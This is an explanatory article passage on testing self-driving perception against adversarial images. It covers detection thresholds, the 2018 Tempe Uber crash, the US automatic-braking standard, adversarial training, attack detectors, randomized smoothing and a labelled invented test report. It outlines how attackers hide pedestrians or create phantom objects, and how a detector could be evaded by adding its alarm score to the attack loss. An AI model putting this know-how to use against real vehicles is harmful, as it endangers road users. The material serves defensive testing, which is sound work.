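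The maximum likelihood rule doesn't require anyone to weight each kind of error by hand. As Rottmann and colleagues describe it, the rule divides each class's probability by how often that class appears at the same place in the training images, then picks the class with the largest result. If a pixel has a probability of 0.05 for person and 0.90 for road, and persons appear there in 1% of images and road in 80%, the results are 5 and 1.1, so the pixel is labelled as a person. On Cityscapes, the rule overlooked significantly fewer people but had lower precision. Frequency is also a poor substitute for harm, because a rare class may be harmless. Rottmann and colleagues suggest using the rule more cautiously, to mark places where the usual rule may have overlooked someone.

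Their uncertainty measures can also reveal false segments. With one of the networks, a small model based on these measures was right about 82% of segments in clean Cityscapes images, compared with 75% for a naive baseline. A tester could combine a low threshold with a filter based on this model, but would have to count how many real pedestrians the filter removes.

### What an attacker does to the threshold

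An object's margin is the difference between its score and the threshold. An attacker has to lower a pedestrian's score by more than this margin to hide the pedestrian, or raise a background score above the threshold to create a phantom object.

| Threshold | Margin of a pedestrian scored 0.9 | Margin of background scored 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | None, already a phantom |

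Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore makes the pedestrian harder to hide and a phantom easier to create. The size of these margins depends on the scale. Networks usually compute such scores from log-odds, and on that scale the pedestrian's margin grows from 2.2 to 3.6 and the background's shrinks from 2.9 to 1.6. Neither scale shows how large a perturbation must be to cause an error, so the tester has to run the attacks to find out.

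A perturbation can create a phantom object by raising a single background box above the score threshold, so only the smallest margin between a background box's score and the threshold matters. If the highest score among 1,000 background boxes is 0.15, that box is only 0.05 below a threshold of 0.2.

An attack also undermines the cost rule, because a score of 0.01 corresponds to one real object in 100 only on images like those used for calibration. After an attack, a score of 0.01 may belong to a pedestrian whom the model would otherwise have scored 0.9. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because the attacker can target whatever value the car uses. Testers should run a new hiding attack and a new phantom attack at each candidate threshold, then compare the two error rates. Reusing the output of an old attack at a new threshold would make that threshold look safer than it is.

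### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car, and it reported no sensor failures. The official NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a system that delayed braking to guard against false alarms.

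| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her and the system classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 2.7 s | The label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The label changed to "bicycle", with a path outside the car's lane |
| 1.5 s | The label changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The label changed back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and the system recognised an emergency |
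| 1.2 s to 0.2 s | The system suppressed braking |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The car was travelling at 39 mph just before the impact. The system detected the pedestrian but repeatedly mislabelled her. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. A test that counted only missed objects would not have revealed this failure.

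Uber deliberately suppressed braking for one second because, it told investigators, it feared extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to step in, although the system gave no alert when the suppression began. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the impact.

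Estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that the changing labels contributed more to the collision than the suppression did. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the system detected the emergency. Without the suppression, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had taken full effect at once. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with both limits.

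The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

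A fixed delay is a crude way to reduce false alarms, because it applies equally to an object the system has tracked for five seconds and to one that has just appeared. Whenever a developer adds a filter against phantoms, testers should measure how long the system takes to brake after it first detects a real object.

### The US automatic-braking rule

American regulators have written both kinds of failure into one standard. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations, covers new cars and light trucks. It sets these tests, among others:

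- The car must warn the driver and brake without touching a stationary vehicle ahead, from any test speed between 10 and 80 km/h.
- It must also avoid touching a pedestrian dummy, in tests that include darkness.
- It must not brake sharply when driven at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying on the road.
- It must not brake sharply when driven at 80 km/h between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

In the tests for false activation, any braking the system adds must stay below 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s². A car that braked for a phantom at just under that rate for one second would lose almost 9 km/h and still pass.

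The two false-activation tests cover a metal object that might confuse a radar and a gap between cars. Both take place in daylight, and neither involves a phantom pedestrian. All the standard's tests exclude rain and fog and require clean sensors. Passing therefore shows that a car can brake for real objects and avoid braking in those two scenes, but it provides little evidence of how the car handles perturbed images. One requirement relevant to perturbations is that the system must detect when an obstructed sensor degrades its performance and notify the driver.

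The automatic emergency braking rule in force in August 2026 gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. It still has to consider public comments, although the headline of its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the extension as done. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

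### Adversarial training

A threshold moves errors from one type to the other. A defence is worth having if it reduces one type without an equal rise in the other, and the most common attempt is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on perturbed images. Yan and Yin write its aim as:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\right]$$

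The inner part finds the perturbed image x′ that raises the loss most, within the limit ε. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on that image. In practice the developer runs a few attack steps on each training image, updates the model, and repeats.

Song and colleagues used their EroSeg attack for the inner part and included clean images in the loss. The table gives mean IoU in percent for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, with perturbations of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

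| Training | Clean | After 10 attack steps | After 20 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient attack, 7 steps | 46.7 | 30.6 | 21.9 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.4 | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.9 | 33.1 | 25.4 |

Training with seven EroSeg steps lowered the score on clean images by 9 points and raised it by 24 under the 20-step attack. Under that attack, EroSeg was less than one point ahead of the best rival training method, both here and on PSPNet. Training on perturbed images mattered far more than which attack produced them.

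The scores under attack are probably too high. They fell by almost 8 points when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, so a longer attack would lower them further. The gradient attack was also the plain version, and newer attacks have lowered other hardened models' scores more than it did. Mean IoU doesn't show whether the 9 points lost on clean images came from ragged outlines or missed pedestrians.

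In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) come closer to separating the errors by attacking each part of the YOLOv4 detector's loss in turn on KITTI. When pixel values could change by up to 4, a ten-step attack on objectness lowered mAP by 51.7 points, while attacks on box position and class lowered it by 4.1 and 2.6 points. The objectness attack produced many phantom objects in their example images.

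New versions of the detector were trained in several ways. The full method computes one perturbation from each of the three parts of the loss and trains on the most damaging one together with the clean image. A simpler version uses only the objectness perturbation.

| Training on KITTI | mAP under the objectness attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% |
| Position perturbations only | 37.9% |
| Class perturbations only | 39.3% |
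| Full method | 42.3% |
| Objectness perturbations only | 49.4% |

The undefended detector scored 80.1% on clean images. Choi and Tian give no clean scores for the defended detectors, so it is unclear how much accuracy on clean images, if any, the defences sacrifice. On a second set of traffic images, the full method did best, raising mAP from 22.2% to 34.8%. This suggests that no single training perturbation suits every dataset.

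The objectness attack mostly added phantoms, so the defended detectors probably report fewer of them, but only a count would confirm this. A detector that learns to keep background scores low under attack might also score faint pedestrians lower. Developers should therefore train and test detectors on perturbations that hide objects as well as those that add phantoms.

### Detecting attacks

A developer can leave the model alone and try to recognise perturbed images. Maag and Fischer, in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, use only the class probabilities that the network outputs:

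1. Measure the uncertainty at each pixel in three ways, including entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes.
2. Average each measure over the image, and add the average probability of each class. With 19 classes, this gives 22 numbers per image.
3. Train a simple classifier on these numbers, using clean images and images perturbed by one weak attack.
4. Use it to recognise images perturbed by other attacks.

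On Cityscapes, it sorted up to 96.9% of images correctly against the pedestrian-hiding attack of Metzen and colleagues, a good result for an attack that leaves most of the scene intact. It was less accurate on untargeted attacks with many steps, which can fill large areas with one wrong class at high confidence.

Three things make the figure optimistic for a car. Maag and Fischer report accuracy at the best of 40 alarm thresholds, while a car has to fix its threshold in advance. They also assume that the attacker may know the segmentation model but doesn't know or attack the detector. An attacker who did know it could subtract the alarm score A from the loss and search for a perturbation that hides the pedestrian quietly:

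$$J_{\text{total}}(x) = J_{\text{hide}}(x) - \lambda A(x)$$

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding the alarm. The third problem is the number of frames. At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags only 5% of clean images would raise a false alarm once a second on average. Unfamiliar streets could make this worse, as they did for the corruption predictor of Bozoukov and colleagues.

The alarm also doesn't restore the hidden pedestrian to the segmentation. If the car slows down after each alarm, the defence replaces some misses with needless braking, and an attacker can trigger the alarm to make the car brake. If the car ignores the camera instead, it may miss objects that only the camera can detect.

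### Certified defences and patches

Certified defences offer a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change an output. Yan and Yin describe randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If the most common class wins with probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has probability p<sub>B</sub>, the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below:

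$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, then R is about 82.

That is very little for a street image. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 82, spread evenly over a Cityscapes image, changes each colour value by only 0.03, while the faint patterns in most of the attacks above change values by up to 8 or 10. The guarantee would hold against a strong change to a few pixels, but not against those patterns.

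In segmentation, the vote is held at every pixel. If each pixel's guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, around 2,100 of the 2.1 million guarantees may be false, enough to cover several distant pedestrians. The tester therefore has to correct for the number of pixels, which weakens the guarantees still further.

A certificate covers both misses and phantoms because it guarantees that the label won't change in either direction. The label may still be wrong, since a pedestrian whom the model labels as road on the clean image can receive a certificate for "road". Noise this strong may also hide pedestrians who appear small in the image, so testers should look for extra misses at long range.

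Patches need a different method because they change a few pixels a lot. Maag and Fischer mention demasked smoothing, which hides different parts of the image in separate copies and has another model fill them in from the surroundings. If the hidden parts of a copy cover the whole patch, the patch can't affect that copy. The same step could also remove a small pedestrian from the image.

### Other sensors and a second braking system

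As the calculation for a camera and a LiDAR showed, accepting an object that either sensor detects reduces misses but adds phantoms, while requiring both sensors to detect it does the opposite. Rules for combining redundant sensors therefore need to be tested for both types of error, just as thresholds do.

Having several sensors doesn't always give a car several independent chances to recognise an object correctly. The Tempe car, a Volvo, had LiDAR, radar and cameras, but the software fused their data into one label and one predicted path, so a mistake at that stage affected everything downstream. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have acted separately, but Uber had switched them off. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety redundancy and that making the systems available again after the crash restored one.

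Suppose the main system fails to brake for 5% of pedestrians in danger and a separate one fails for 10%. If the failures are independent and either system can brake, both fail in 0.5% of cases. But adding the second system also increases needless braking. If the main system brakes needlessly once every 10,000 km and the other once every 20,000 km, the car brakes needlessly three times every 20,000 km. If a perturbation fools both systems, their failures are no longer independent, so the tester should attack them together as well as separately.

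### Comparing defences fairly

| Defence | Error it should reduce | Error it may raise | Clean score | Attacked score | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EroSeg training, DeepLabV3 | All types, not separated | All types on clean images | Mean IoU from 60.1% to 50.9% | From 1.5% to 25.4% | Apparently had the trained model, but used a plain attack |
| Objectness training, YOLOv4 | Probably phantoms | Possibly misses | mAP of 80.1% before, not reported after | From 28.4% to 49.4% | Yes |
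| Uncertainty-based detection | Unnoticed misses | Needless slowing | Masks unchanged | Up to 96.9% of images sorted correctly | Knew the model, not the detector |
| Randomized smoothing | Misses and phantoms from very small changes | Misses of small objects | Depends on the noise | Guaranteed within R | Makes no difference within R |
| Separate braking system | Failures to brake | Needless braking | Depends on the system | Depends on whether one attack fools both | Has to be tested |

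The attacked scores in the table can't be ranked, because the tasks, datasets and attacks differ. Even on one model, a comparison at a fixed threshold can mislead, as these invented results show:

| Model | Confidence threshold | Pedestrians missed under attack | Phantoms per 100 attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.5 | 30% | 2 |
| Defended | 0.5 | 20% | 9 |
| Undefended | 0.3 | 19% | 8 |

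At a threshold of 0.5, the defence seems to prevent a third of the misses, but only because it raises the scores of everything in the image. Lowering the undefended model's threshold to 0.3 results in slightly fewer misses and phantom objects than the defence does, and requires no extra training. Testers should compare miss rates at the same phantom rate, recomputing the attacks for each model and threshold.

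### A sample test report

The following report is for an invented instance segmentation model, before and after adversarial training. It begins with the settings that someone would need to repeat the test:

- Images: 1,000 street scenes from drives left out of training, with 200 pedestrians and cyclists within 22 metres and 800 further away.
- Thresholds: the confidence threshold is 0.2, as in the car, and a match needs an IoU above 0.5.
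- Perturbation: one universal pattern per attack, changing colour values by at most 8. The tester added steps until the error rate stopped rising.
- Attacker: knows the model, the thresholds and the defence.
- Aim: a separate attack for each row, so the rows do not add up to one output.

| Error | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
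| Missed within 22 m, of 200 | 2 | 4 | 90 | 24 |
| Missed beyond 22 m, of 800 | 64 | 96 | 520 | 280 |
| Phantoms in the car's lane | 1 | 3 | 60 | 45 |
| Phantoms elsewhere | 12 | 20 | 310 | 150 |
| Mislabelled, of 1,000 | 15 | 22 | 180 | 90 |
| Masks shrunk by over 10%, of 1,000 | 20 | 45 | 210 | 160 |
| Masks enlarged by over 10%, of 1,000 | 18 | 60 | 90 | 130 |

A closed-loop test then repeats the same attacks at 50 km/h, with 100 drives per cell and another car following one second behind.

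| Attack and outcome | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pedestrian: collisions | 38 | 9 |
| Hidden pedestrian: median impact speed | 31 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Phantom in the lane: needless hard braking | 41 | 35 |
| Phantom in the lane: hit from behind | 14 | 12 |
| Shrunk mask: passed a parked car with under 25 cm to spare | 6 | 7 |

The defence clearly helps against hidden pedestrians. It does little to prevent phantoms in the lane, and it makes enlarged masks more common with or without an attack, so the car may fail to use gaps it could have fitted through. A developer whose cars drive mostly on motorways, where stopping for a phantom is most dangerous, might reasonably look for a different defence.

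The clean test included too few pedestrians to justify accepting the trade yet. Out of 200 nearby pedestrians, the defended model missed four and the undefended model missed two. The difference could be chance, or the defence could double the rate of the most dangerous error in ordinary driving. Reliably distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 2% one would take roughly 2,300 independent nearby pedestrians for each model.
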